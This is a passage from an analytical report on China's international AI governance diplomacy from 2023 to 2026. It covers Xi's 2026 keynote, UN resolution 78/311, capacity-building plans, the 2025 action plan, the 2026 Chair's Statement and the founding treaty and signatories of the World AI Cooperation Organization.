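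The sovereignty principle also concerns a different kind of harm, in which one country misuses AI against another. Cultural erosion can happen without anyone intending it. A model that has learned mostly from English text, for example, may handle Swahili or Lao badly and nudge its users towards American assumptions. Xi's passage is therefore broader than the 2023 principle, but it is less demanding. Under the principle, suppliers should obey local law, whereas Xi did not say what they should do about culture, such as training on more languages or letting local institutions test a model before its release.

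Xi also changed the role of "humanity's common values". The 2023 initiative called for AI development to conform to them and listed six: peace, development, equity, justice, democracy and freedom. In 2026 he wanted them to shape "the values of AI", a phrase that treats AI systems as having values of their own, and he didn't list them. The same paragraph of the speech calls for protecting each country's uniqueness, and it isn't obvious how the two goals fit together. Developers have to decide how a model will respond to questions about religion or protest, for example, and a common standard will sometimes require a different response from a national one.

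The phrase "new historical injustice" changes the tone of the equality principle more than its content. The 2023 initiative referred to a "gap" to bridge, which need not be anybody's fault, while "injustice" suggests a wrong and "new historical" suggests that there were earlier ones. Analysts in CNA's *Xi Jinping warns of ‘new historical injustice’ in AI* (2026) connected the phrase to a long-standing story inside China about the consequences of falling behind in earlier technological revolutions. Xi presumably expected other countries to recognise their own past in it. In *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Veronika Blablová of the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), which published the piece, thinks this kind of language turns AI safety and governance into a question of distributing capabilities to states that lack them.

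Xi did not repeat the 2023 demand for more representation and voice for developing countries, and instead spoke of helping them build capacity. He may have thought the demand no longer needed repeating because those countries had begun to join WAICO the day before.

China still holds to the sovereignty principle, and the word's absence from the speech is probably a matter of tone. In November 2025 China resubmitted the 2023 initiative to a UN commission on science and technology as its *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (Chinese government, 2025). In the week of the speech it also presented a paper on cyber governance at the UN that promoted "cyber sovereignty" and each state's freedom to choose its own AI technologies, according to Michael Caster of the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 in the same CEIAS collection.

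### The dispute over sovereignty and diversity

Critics think the state is the main beneficiary of this approach. Arindrajit Basu, a researcher at Leiden University writing for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that China sees AI governance as a way to entrench state control rather than protect individual liberties, and that it wants global rules to match its domestic ones. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, gives the example of a language model from a Chinese company that might automatically censor material about the right to protest, wherever it was used. In this account, Chinese technology and diplomacy support each other, because exports extend the country's power while UN texts make its state-centred approach respectable. Caster says that cyber sovereignty in practice means deference to state control of information.

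Basu's evidence comes from the 2024 UN resolution and the 2025 action plan, but the 2023 initiative may support the argument better. Under it, suppliers must strictly obey local law, including censorship laws. It makes no exception for laws that violate human rights, so the critics seem to be right on this point.

The censoring chatbot supports their case less well. If a Chinese model suppressed talk of protest in a country whose law protected it, the company might well be breaking that law and so violating Beijing's own principle. Basu's example gives reason to doubt that China would apply the principle to its own companies, but it does not show that the principle is bad. Basu also concedes that controls on information have spread in democracies such as India and Indonesia mainly for domestic reasons, not because those countries copied China.

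Johanna Costigan's doubt that Beijing would support Taiwan's language model also concerns Beijing's sincerity. She writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that the model also draws on the languages of Taiwan's ethnic minorities and is partly meant to reduce dependence on Chinese models and training data. On its face, the project does what Xi recommended by keeping a small society's culture out of a larger society's AI models.

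Costigan is almost certainly right about Beijing, although she is making a prediction and does not point to any Chinese move against the model. Chinese officials could reply that the promise was never meant for Taiwan, because they regard Taiwan as part of China and Xi spoke in Chinese of the cultural uniqueness of "each country" (*geguo*). But that reading would mean that the passage protects only cultures with a recognised state to represent them, and gives no clear protection to a minority language inside any country, including China.

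Chinese scholars reply that the present arrangements leave out most of the world. Xue Lan, who heads an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University, said in CCTV's *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026) that some languages and cultures in developing countries may not be adequately represented as AI spreads, and called inclusiveness China's consistent position. In *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (2026), Yao, of Fudan University, links weak support for local languages with developing countries' inadequate role in writing international rules. The Chinese delegation had raised the issue of representation at the Bletchley Park summit, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023). The concern had some justification, since only three of the 28 countries there (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) were African.

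Officials from developing countries have supported parts of this argument, but the evidence is limited and comes largely from Chinese sources. When China proposed its data rules in 2020, a Tanzanian government spokesman, Hassan Abbasi, praised them for protecting national sovereignty, according to the Chinese embassy there. The Philippine foreign secretary, speaking for the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, said the rules reflected the common concerns of all countries, according to a Chinese government summary. Both were discussing data, not AI. Kendra Schaefer, in the DigiChina forum, gives a more independent reason to take the grievance seriously. She says Xi is betting that developing countries will be wary of taking rules from institutions they did not build.

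The complaint about exclusion is fair, but it supports wider participation more than it supports the rules China proposes. China wrote the 2023 initiative itself and announced it as a finished text, so most countries had no part in writing it either. A country's equal right to develop AI also does not determine what its citizens may use it to say.

Many developing countries don't seem to want to choose between these positions. Basu finds them willing to consider China's emphasis on the state and public order, but also interested in human-rights safeguards and in working with the United States and Europe. Basu wrote in May 2026 that they had not backed the new institutions China was proposing, but that part of the assessment is now out of date, because the WAICO treaty received 29 signatures that July. Signing the treaty doesn't mean that a country accepts China's view of what a state may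 do with information. According to a United Nations transcript, one speaker at the Shanghai meeting praised China's open-source strategy, asked for affordable computing power for developing countries, and said that human rights must be protected.

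## The 2024 UN resolution and capacity-building plan

China alone submitted the 2023 initiative to the UN, in a letter. Less than nine months later, on 1 July 2024, the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI capacity-building. Wang Yi (2024) put the number of co-sponsors at 143, about three-quarters of the UN's members, in *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*. China won this support by focusing on the least disputed of its 2023 principles, help for developing countries, and softening or dropping most of the others.

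### Resolution 78/311

The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), covers only non-military AI. It encourages governments to include AI in their national development plans and to protect linguistic diversity, including in training data for language models. It says countries that can afford it should offer others training, joint laboratories, technical help and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", so nobody has to hand over technology against their will.

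All of this is voluntary, and the resolution specifies no sum of money. The only task with a deadline is the secretary-general's report on developing countries' difficulties, which is due at the Assembly's eightieth session and must be prepared "within existing resources". The Assembly adopted the text by consensus, so no government objected strongly enough to force a vote, though some may have disliked particular clauses.

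China held four rounds of consultations with other member states, according to Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024). The resulting resolution differs considerably from the 2023 initiative. It repeatedly mentions human rights and insists on respect for them, while the initiative does not mention them. The initiative's equal *rights* to develop and use AI became equal *opportunities*, "while respecting intellectual property rights". Basu describes the resolution as connecting AI with national sovereignty, but it does not contain the word "sovereignty". The closest it comes is a series of references to the UN Charter and to countries' own needs, policies and priorities.

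The resolution reduced the initiative's complaint about exclusive groups and coercive measures to a call for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". Its preamble adds a concern that actions contrary to international law could hinder AI development. China can read this as criticism of American chip controls, but the United States presumably considers those controls lawful and can read the concern as not applying to them.

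The resolution asks developed countries and "those developing countries in a position to do so" to give more help. This wording allowed China to act as a donor without giving up its claim to be a developing country.

### Overlap with the American resolution

The Assembly had already adopted a US-led resolution on AI, 78/265, that March. More than 120 other states co-sponsored or backed it, according to UN News (2024), and it too passed without a vote. The first draft's 55 sponsors included Zambia, later China's partner in this work, but not China itself. China still joined the consensus, and its own resolution reaffirms the American one.

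The American and Chinese resolutions have much in common despite their sponsors' rivalry. Both begin their operative paragraphs by resolving to bridge AI and other digital divides "between and within countries". Both cover only non-military AI, set the same condition on technology transfer and share much of a sentence about multilingual training data. The draft of the American text, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), already has a long paragraph on assistance to developing countries. China in effect expanded that part into a whole resolution.

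Most of what the Chinese resolution left out of the American one concerned safety. The American text lists 17 measures for governments to promote, including testing AI systems before release, letting outsiders report faults and misuse, labelling AI-generated content, and explaining automated decisions to the people they affect. The Chinese text repeats the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" but has no comparable list. It is also milder on human rights. The American resolution calls on states to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law, whereas the Chinese one includes only a general duty to respect human rights.

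A government could support both without contradicting itself, and the whole Assembly did.

### From the Shanghai Declaration to the capacity-building plan

WAIC opened three days after the Assembly adopted China's resolution, and the conference issued the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance on 4 July. The non-binding declaration covers more than the resolution, with sections on development, safety, governance, public participation and social well-being.

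China and the UN held a first workshop on AI capacity-building in Shanghai from 3 to 6 September 2024, and Guterres attended the opening, according to SHEITC's *The Workshop on AI Capacity Building Seminar held in Shanghai* (2024). Wang said nearly 40 countries took part. On 25 September, Wang announced the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All at a meeting in New York that China hosted with Zambia.

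The foreign ministry's English text of the capacity-building plan has five aims and ten actions. The blog post *AI Within the Cognitive Cage of the "Official" (士)* (2025) reprints it in full. In his speech, Wang matched most of the actions to the aims.

| Aim | China's actions |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 1. Develop AI infrastructure and joint laboratories with other countries |
| AI in industry | 2. Cooperate on AI models and their use in health, farming, education, manufacturing and poverty reduction |
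| | 3. Apply AI to climate change, biodiversity and green development |
| | 4. Set up an international cooperation platform and build open-source communities |
| Skills | 5. Run short and medium-term programmes for developing countries |
| | 6. Hold ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025 |
| | 7. Spread AI literacy, with particular attention to women and children |
| Data | 8. Develop language and data resources and counter discrimination |
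| | 9. Improve data infrastructure and promote fair use of global data |
| Safety | 10. Share policies and methods for testing, certifying and regulating AI |

Only the sixth action has a number and a date. In eight of the ten, China says only that it is "ready to" do something, which leaves a lot to whoever takes up the offer. The plan has no budget and does not specify whether "AI infrastructure" includes chips or computing power.

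China did not need anyone's agreement for the plan, which omits some of the compromises made in July. "Sovereign equality" is the first of its principles. The term "human rights" is again absent, although the plan refers to the digital rights of women and children. In his speech, Wang returned to equal rights for all countries and warned against using AI as a tool for "maintaining hegemony". China seems to have accepted the human-rights language to reach a consensus, without adopting it as its own.

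In the blog post's interpretation, the plan is a system of international cooperation with China at its core, under the cover of the UN. This is a strong claim to base on a list of training courses and joint laboratories, but the plan's text gives it some support. The plan opens by upholding the UN's "central and coordinating role" in development cooperation, yet none of its ten actions gives a task to a UN agency. China did present the plan to the UN's members, in a letter dated 15 October 2024.

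### The Group of Friends

Wang also proposed a Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building. Groups of friends are common at the UN. They are informal circles of countries interested in a subject, without the power to bind anyone. This one first met on 3 December 2024, with China and Zambia as co-chairs. (It did not table resolution 78/311, as Basu has it. China did that with an earlier core group of countries, according to a summary of a 2025 side event from the United Nations.)

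Representatives of more than 80 other countries, including the United States, Britain and France, attended the first meeting, according to China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation*. A side event in May 2025 drew more than 70 countries. Over 120 people from more than 50 countries and international organisations attended a special meeting in May 2026, according to the China Association for Science and Technology's *Special Meeting of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation* (2026).

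These figures measure attendance rather than membership. They seem to show a decline, but launches usually draw high attendance, and the 2026 meeting was partly a showcase for Chinese scientists, who spoke on subjects such as deep-space computing and disaster prevention.

At that meeting, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, said the Group had held four open meetings and three workshops in China, with nearly 200 representatives of member states (Fu, 2026, *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*). Another workshop, for Africa and the Asia-Pacific, was due in Zhejiang province at the end of the month, co-hosted by the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs. Fu also credited "various projects" with strengthening cooperation between developing countries, but named none of them.

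That is a modest output for a year and a half. By May 2026 the Group mainly held meetings and recruited people for courses in China. It may still help China's diplomats try out ideas on dozens of delegations at once. Fu, for example, asked members to help advance the UN's new scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI.

Lingua Sinica, which is critical of Chinese diplomacy, points out that "friendship" in the Communist Party's vocabulary usually implies accommodating China's core interests. This is a reasonable warning about Chinese diplomacy in general, but it is weaker as a reading of the Group's name. The term is the UN's own, and it is hard to believe that the American, British and French diplomats at the launch thought they were promising to accommodate China's interests.

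Zambia shares the chair for its own reasons. Its ambassador, Chola Milambo, called in May 2026 for investment in local engineers, technicians and institutions so that developing countries could shape how AI is used rather than simply receive it, according to iAfrica. Courses in China help with this only if participants have the resources to use their training when they return home.

### Why governments put capacity-building first

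The best evidence of demand for capacity-building comes from the consultations for the Global Dialogue, which the UN held in Geneva in July 2026. Over six months, governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups sent more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first.

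The split is real but easy to exaggerate. The consultation form, which appears in the OECD's submission (2026), let each respondent choose up to four priorities from a list, so a government that chose capacity-building could also choose safety. The result therefore does not show that governments think safety is unimportant, or that they would give it up in exchange for training.

Their preference still makes sense, because most UN members are developing countries whose immediate danger is being left out. Guterres's July 2025 report on financing AI capacity-building warned that countries without enough capacity might become mere consumers of technology designed elsewhere, or suppliers of resources for it. A minister in Lusaka can do something about a shortage of engineers but has almost no influence over how a laboratory in California or Hangzhou tests its next model. Academics and campaign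 groups don't have to staff a ministry, so they can more easily focus first on AI's risks.

Capacity-building is also easy to agree on, because resolution 78/311 lets donors decide what to give and recipients decide what to accept. Serious safety rules would have to constrain someone, most obviously American and Chinese companies, and the UN would then need both governments to consent. The 143 co-sponsorships are therefore good evidence that countries want help with AI, but not that they want China's version of AI governance, especially since the General Assembly had approved the American text three months earlier.

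China has nonetheless benefited from making the offer. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that it has gained diplomatic influence in developing countries by presenting itself as a provider of public goods. They also expect the spread of Chinese rules and standards to make selling AI abroad easier for Chinese companies and costlier for American ones. They are American critics with a case to make, but the commercial motive is also plain in the 2024 plan, which offers to deepen cooperation on "AI industry and supply chain".

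Capacity-building and safety are also compatible priorities. A regulator with no engineers cannot check whether a hospital's diagnostic system is safe, so some capacity-building is safety work. The tenth action in China's plan reflects this, although it is among the vaguest of the ten.

### What Xi claimed in 2026

The public goods Xi listed in his keynote include the resolution, which he said passed by consensus, and the 2024 capacity-building plan. He did not list the Group of Friends or the Shanghai Declaration. He also listed the AI Plus International Cooperation Initiative, a September 2025 proposal for using AI in economic and social development.

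Xi may have left out the Declaration and the 2025 action plan because both were formally the conference's documents rather than China's. Chinese diplomats do not always make that distinction, however. Two months earlier, Fu had included the action plan among the initiatives China had "put forward and advanced". Xi may also have left out the Group because a forum shared with Zambia would have looked small next to a new treaty organisation.

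In his July 2026 speech, Xi called for help with capacity-building in the Global South "to bridge the AI and digital divides", the same aim that opens the 2024 plan. In its own plan that month, China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, promised more support for capacity-building, according to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

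Xi's 5,000 places over five years come to 1,000 a year, about double the estimated rate under the 2024 plan, so the increase is smaller than it appears from the total alone. If the nearly 200 people in Fu's figure all attended the Group's three workshops, each workshop had about 65 participants. At that size, the ten workshops promised in 2024 would provide about 650 places in the 15 months to the end of 2025, or roughly 520 a year.

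Xi also changed who would deliver the help, giving regional groupings and WAICO a part in it. He called the UN's role "important", while the 2024 plan had called it "central and coordinating". The change in wording may not mean much, since Fu was still using "central" in May. But the new pledges are narrower than the 2024 plan, with no specific counterpart to its offers on language data or methods for testing AI.

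## The 2025 action plan and the proposal for a new organisation

Under the 2024 capacity-building plan, China offered developing countries help mainly through separate workshops and joint projects. On 26 July 2025, at the opening of that year's WAIC, Premier Li Qiang proposed a permanent international organisation for AI cooperation, the future WAICO. The conference released the 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day, but the plan does not mention the organisation.

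### Li Qiang's speech

The government did not publish the full text of Li's speech, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from an AI safety organisation whose staff attended the speech. The available sources are official summaries and press reports, which differ in emphasis.

In Xinhua's summary, Li called AI a new engine of growth and said it must remain a tool that humans control. WIPO's *Global Solidarity in the AI Era* (2025), a notice from the UN's intellectual property agency, lists his three suggestions as wider access to AI, more cooperation on innovation and stronger joint governance. The risks he named included hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), deepfakes and the proliferation of AI, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Job losses and economic upheaval also came up, according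 to Bloomberg Tax's *China Premier Warns of AI 'Monopoly' as US Effort Quickens* (2025).

Li's most pointed remarks appeared in the foreign press. The South African site TechCentral reported his warning that monopoly and restrictions would make AI an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that he also listed a shortage of AI chips and limits on exchanges of talent as bottlenecks. Neither Xinhua's English summary nor China Daily's report includes these remarks. Perhaps their editors thought that a complaint about chip shortages clashed with an offer to share Chinese technology with the world.

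Concordia AI found Li's main messages very similar to those of his 2024 speech. The real news was the organisation.

### WAICO as first proposed

Xinhua gave the first details on 27 July, in *Chinese government proposes creation of global AI cooperation organization* (2025), citing unnamed "sources involved in the matter". The government was "tentatively considering" Shanghai for the headquarters, to make use of the city's strength in AI. A fuller statement in Chinese, which appears in China Daily's *世界人工智能合作组织 global AI cooperation organization* (2025), sets three goals:

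1. Match supply with demand, so that countries with AI technology and countries that want it can find each other.
2. Help the Global South build capacity and benefit equally from AI.
3. Gradually form a global framework of rules and standards that has broad consensus.

The same statement promises respect for sovereignty and describes the organisation as a useful supplement to the UN, which would remain the main channel for AI governance. This reassurance was sensible because the UN was then setting up two AI bodies, which many of the countries China hoped to attract had supported.

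The announcements contained no charter, list of members, budget, voting rules or date. In *总部考虑设在上海,欢迎各国参与筹备,中国倡议建立世界AI合作组织*, an article for the Chinese newspaper Global Times, Wang and Wen (2025) acknowledged that the details and timing were undisclosed and said China welcomed countries willing to help with the preparations. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu made that invitation to a roundtable of more than 30 countries, including Russia, South Africa, Qatar, South Korea and Germany. Concordia AI concluded that planning was at an early stage.

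Leaving the details open had a diplomatic advantage, because governments are more likely to join a body they can help design. But China had already chosen the body's purposes and probable seat, so it was inviting other governments to work out the details within a framework it had set.

*China's WAICO proposal and the reordering of global AI governance* (Xu, 2025), a commentary for the state broadcaster CGTN, described the proposed organisation as having a fund financed by a royalty on commercial AI revenue, voting rights for companies and several tiers of membership. Neither Xinhua's announcement nor the Chinese statement includes any of these features, and they may be Xu's own ideas.

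On 1 September 2025, five weeks after Li's speech, Xi announced the Global Governance Initiative, a wider programme into which China could fit the proposal, at a Shanghai Cooperation Organization meeting in Tianjin. China Policy's *GGI concept paper released* lists its five principles as sovereign equality, the international rule of law, multilateralism, a people-centred approach and real results. The initiative covers international institutions in general, and its concept paper names AI as one of several urgent problems, along with climate change, debt, cyberspace and outer space, according to *GGI*, from Kenya's national broadcaster KBC. Later that month Ma applied the initiative to AI at the UN, where he called for "equal participation, equal decision-making and equal benefits" for all countries, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends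 the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025). Chinese officials describe WAICO as a way of carrying out the Global Governance Initiative, but they made that connection afterwards, since China's AI proposals predate the initiative.

### The plan's 13 points

The official English text of the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025) is addressed to governments, international organisations, companies, researchers and individual citizens. Its preamble lists six principles, including respect for national sovereignty. The points that follow cover a wide range of AI policy, from clean power to software copyright.

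The first three points of the action plan are about growth: joint action, innovation and the spread of AI through industry. The next four cover the inputs AI needs: infrastructure, open-source software, data and energy. Points 8 to 10 cover technical standards, the use of AI by public services, and safety. The last three deal with the UN, capacity-building and forums where companies and researchers can meet.

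Some of the action plan's proposals are fairly specific, including technical safety guidelines for open-source communities (point 5), a global platform for sharing data (point 6) and common standards for AI's energy and water use (point 7). Point 12 proposes platforms for countries to recognise one another's safety assessments, which could save a small regulator from repeating tests that a larger one has already done.

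None of the points has a deadline or a budget, and they repeatedly use the phrase "we need to" without specifying who should go first. Concordia AI noted that the plan names no government body to carry it out. In July 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's coordinator for AI, said that China had "advanced the implementation" of the plan, according to the ministry's *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026). One request was met quickly. Point 11 called for the early operation of a UN scientific panel on AI and a UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and by late September 2025 the General Assembly had passed the resolution on both, as Ma (2025) noted in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*. But UN members had been negotiating that resolution anyway, so its passage is weak evidence of the plan's influence.

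### Whether anyone adopted the plan

Accounts of the plan's release use different verbs, and the difference matters because "adopted" implies that the people present agreed to the plan. The foreign ministry said the conference "published" the plan, and Xinhua wrote that it "was issued at the conference". China Daily reported that the conference adopted it, both on the day and in a longer article, *Nation boosts global AI governance* (Cao, 2025). *A new paradigm* (Liu, 2025), a China Daily opinion piece, went further and credited "China and global partners" with initiating it jointly.

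Most of the evidence suggests that the plan was not adopted. None of these accounts mentions a vote or a list of supporting countries. More than 1,000 people attended the opening ceremony, including company executives and academics who could not commit a government. The ministers and officials at the roundtable could have endorsed a text, but Concordia AI reported no immediate outputs from it. KBC's *Toward a Shared Future* quotes a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, as saying the plan reflected "China's wisdom and contribution", an odd description of a text agreed by dozens of governments. The host almost certainly wrote the plan and issued it in the conference's name, and "adopted" is probably loose newspaper wording.

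### The American plan of 23 July

Three days before Li spoke, the Trump administration published its own AI Action Plan. In *The US Aims to Win the AI Race*, Mok (2025) reports that the plan runs to 28 pages and came with three executive orders, and acknowledges that the timing may have been a coincidence. China is unlikely to have drafted 13 points and a proposal for an international organisation in three days. But Trump had ordered the American plan early in his second term, so Beijing had months of notice of it.

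The American and Chinese plans have very different aims. The White House's web page for *America's AI Action Plan* begins with "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan's three parts are faster innovation, more infrastructure at home, and leadership in diplomacy and security. The third part includes exporting American AI to allies, enforcing chip controls more strictly, and countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. The Chinese plan does not describe a race or an adversary, and it treats the UN as the main channel for making rules.

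Just Security's *The AI Action Plans* argues that the American and Chinese strategies are converging despite the rhetoric. In its account, both governments want to spread AI through their own economies, promote exports and open-source models, and treat safety as a real but secondary concern. The article also finds the American plan more detailed on safety, because it names categories of risk and the agencies that should test for them.

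The argument is persuasive about policy but less so about the two texts, because they have different purposes. The American plan gives instructions to federal agencies, while the Chinese plan makes suggestions to the whole world. Its closest domestic counterpart is the State Council's AI Plus document, which came out a month later. Comparing the two plans therefore makes China look more cooperative than comparing two domestic documents would. The State Council's 2017 plan, which told Chinese officials to seize a first-mover advantage, is much closer in tone to the American plan.

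Some of the contrast is real, though. The United States planned to reserve its best technology for countries that joined its side, as Just Security also notes, while China invited everyone. Openness suited China, which trailed in computing power and wanted other governments to object to American export controls.

### The 13 points beside the 15 of 2026

The 2026 conference produced the 15-point Chair's Statement rather than a second action plan, but the statement covers many of the same topics as the 2025 plan. In the table, "new" means absent from the 2025 plan, and "dropped" means that at most a trace remains in the statement.

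| 2025 action plan | 2026 Chair's Statement | Result | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Joint action by all parties | Preamble | Kept | Now a general call for cooperation |
| 2. Innovation | 1 | Kept | Companies should lead; the call to remove technology barriers is gone |
| 3. AI across industries | 2 | Expanded | Adds households and a "token economy" |
| 4. Digital infrastructure | 5, in part | Dropped | Only large computing clusters remain |
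| 5. Open source | 3 | Kept | Adds companies' freedom to choose; loses the safety guidelines |
| 6. Data | 4 | Kept | Adds property rights in data; loses the global sharing platform |
| 6. Diversity of civilisation (a clause) | 15 | Expanded | Becomes a point of its own |
| 7. Energy and environment | 5 | Kept | Matching computing to power supply replaces efficiency standards |
| 8. Technical standards | 14 | Expanded | Adds mutual recognition between countries |
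| 9. Public services as leaders in AI | 2, in two words | Dropped | "Government services" is one item in a list |
| 10. Safety | 7 | Kept | Adds human control; loses testing and research |
| 11. The UN and its Global Digital Compact | 11 | Kept | The compact is gone; equal rights for countries return |
| 12. Capacity-building | 13 | Kept | Relies on the 2024 UN resolution; loses the list of projects |
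| 13. Forums for companies and researchers | None | Dropped | |
| None | 6. Employment | New | |
| None | 8. Leading AI companies and critical infrastructure | New | |
| None | 9. AI agents | New | |
| None | 10. Terrorists and organised crime | New | In the 2023 initiative |
| None | 12. Trade rules and supply chains | New | |

The 2025 plan mentions training and AI literacy but not jobs. Employment is new only by comparison with that plan, since Xi had raised it in his 2018 letter and Li raised it in his speech the day the plan came out. The version of the statement in Jiemian is more definite than the letter or the speech, calling for a systematic assessment of AI's effects on employment and for protection of workers' "rights and dignity".

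The statement's point on AI agents is more novel. The 2025 plan doesn't cover agents, which are programs that act for their users, whereas the statement calls for clear limits on what they may decide and ways to trace their behaviour. The 2025 plan already included tracing for AI services generally, so the statement partly extends an existing measure to agents. China's domestic policy had also addressed agents in August 2025, when the AI Plus document set adoption targets for them.

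The duties of leading companies are new as well. The 2025 plan only encouraged AI companies to talk to one another. The 2026 statement says the world's leading AI companies should develop AI prudently, build guardrails into their models and deploy the most advanced models safely. It names no companies. The description best fits the American leaders, but it is hard to read as excluding DeepSeek or Moonshot AI.

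The wording on trade is cautious: countries "should consider formulating" international economic and trade rules for AI. The closest measure in the 2025 plan was matchmaking events between buyers and sellers, although the 2024 capacity-building plan had already offered cooperation on supply chains. Trade rules could be the most consequential addition, because they are usually binding and could cover the export controls that China objects to. The United States has little incentive to negotiate them for the same reason.

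The "token economy" is the vaguest idea. Tokens are the small units of text or other data that a language model processes, and AI companies commonly charge by the token. The statement describes an economy "built on large language models and led by AI agents" but doesn't explain how it would work. It presumably means a market in which businesses buy AI work by the unit, much as they buy electricity. The phrase appears in a sentence about promoting new kinds of business, so it is more an industrial slogan than a governance proposal.

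In *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement*, a commentary published by Xinhua, Yao (2026) sees the statement as moving from principles towards more concrete subjects, such as agents and large models. The statement is more concrete on those points but less so on others, because it dropped joint laboratories, safety guidelines for open-source software, the named standards bodies and the special attention to women and children. Some of this material moved to a separate plan for international AI cooperation. China's economic planning agency and other departments issued that plan on 17 July 2026, with measures in eight areas that include data, access to computing power and open source, according to the Shanghai government's English-language website. A likely reason is that China now had a government document for its practical offers and no longer needed to include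 them in the conference statement.

The statement's final paragraph also describes WAICO differently. It includes versions of the first two original goals, supporting developing countries and their capacity to use AI, but omits the third, a common framework of rules and standards. The omission may reflect second thoughts about how much rule-making other countries would accept, though one paragraph in a conference statement doesn't show what the treaty allows.

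The keynote contains hardly any of the statement's new material, so it leaves out most of what China added to its AI diplomacy that week. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) did not mention agents, jobs, trade rules, tokens or the duties of companies. He spoke about abuse and malicious use of AI, but not about terrorists or criminals.

### What a chair's statement commits anyone to

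The statement does not commit its participants to anything, legally or politically. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has said that China released the text as host, and delegates had no formal way to object to its wording. This is easy to miss because the preamble records what "the Conference" noted and recognised, and the 15 points use "we should", as if the delegates were speaking together.

The timing also weakens the statement as a record of discussion. A report by the regulatory news service MLex, *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026), is timestamped 06:16 GMT on 17 July, early afternoon in Shanghai on the first day of the four-day conference. The secretary-general of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations did not address the High-Level Meeting until the next morning, according to Kao's *SG Remarks for WAIC High Level Dialogue on Global AI Governance*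 (2026). China must therefore have gathered most of the views it summed up in advance. Diplomats often finish such texts before the leaders arrive, but it means the speeches had little chance to change the statement.

Governments have jointly endorsed texts on AI at other meetings. A week later, China hosted an AI forum in Chengdu for APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic group, where member economies "reaffirmed our commitment" to cooperation in APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026). At the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, 86 countries, including the United States and China, had signed a declaration, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). That declaration was also non-binding, and critics found it too generic to protect the public. Still, a government can be asked why it is ignoring a declaration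 it signed, and the guests in Shanghai did not sign one there.

China is bound by point 8 to some extent, because it chose the wording. Other governments could quote the point to Beijing if a Chinese laboratory released a powerful model without guardrails. They could also quote the 2025 action plan, but China could more easily reply that the plan was the conference's text.

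## The treaty that founded the World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, the day before the Chair's Statement appeared, representatives of 29 governments signed the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. It provides for an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Unlike the statement, the agreement can create legal duties for countries that join, although these are light.

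### From proposal to signature

Li Qiang's proposal of July 2025 did not include a charter or a date. Xi promoted it himself on 1 November at the APEC leaders' meeting in Gyeongju, South Korea. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) includes this step in its account of the preparations. The audience was difficult because APEC includes the United States, Japan and Australia. By the end of July 2026, Brunei, Indonesia, Malaysia, Russia and Vietnam had signed the treaty. They are five of China's 18 fellow APEC members, not counting Hong Kong and Taiwan, which could not have signed.

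On 17 June 2026, China's government released a white paper called *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*. At the launch, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that China was accelerating its preparations for WAICO and welcomed all parties (Zhao, 2026, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*). The signing was 29 days away, so the text was probably close to final, and Wang was in effect inviting countries to sign the treaty rather than help write it.

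Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, published a commentary on the treaty in August 2026. He describes WAICO as multilateral but "devised and so far executed by one state, China".

The treaty went from proposal to signature in less than a year, which is quick for one with this many signatories. This was probably easier because the agreement postpones several awkward decisions, such as what powers the chairperson will have and how much each country will pay.

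### The signatories

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 signatories by region, counting Russia as part of Asia.

| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
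| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |
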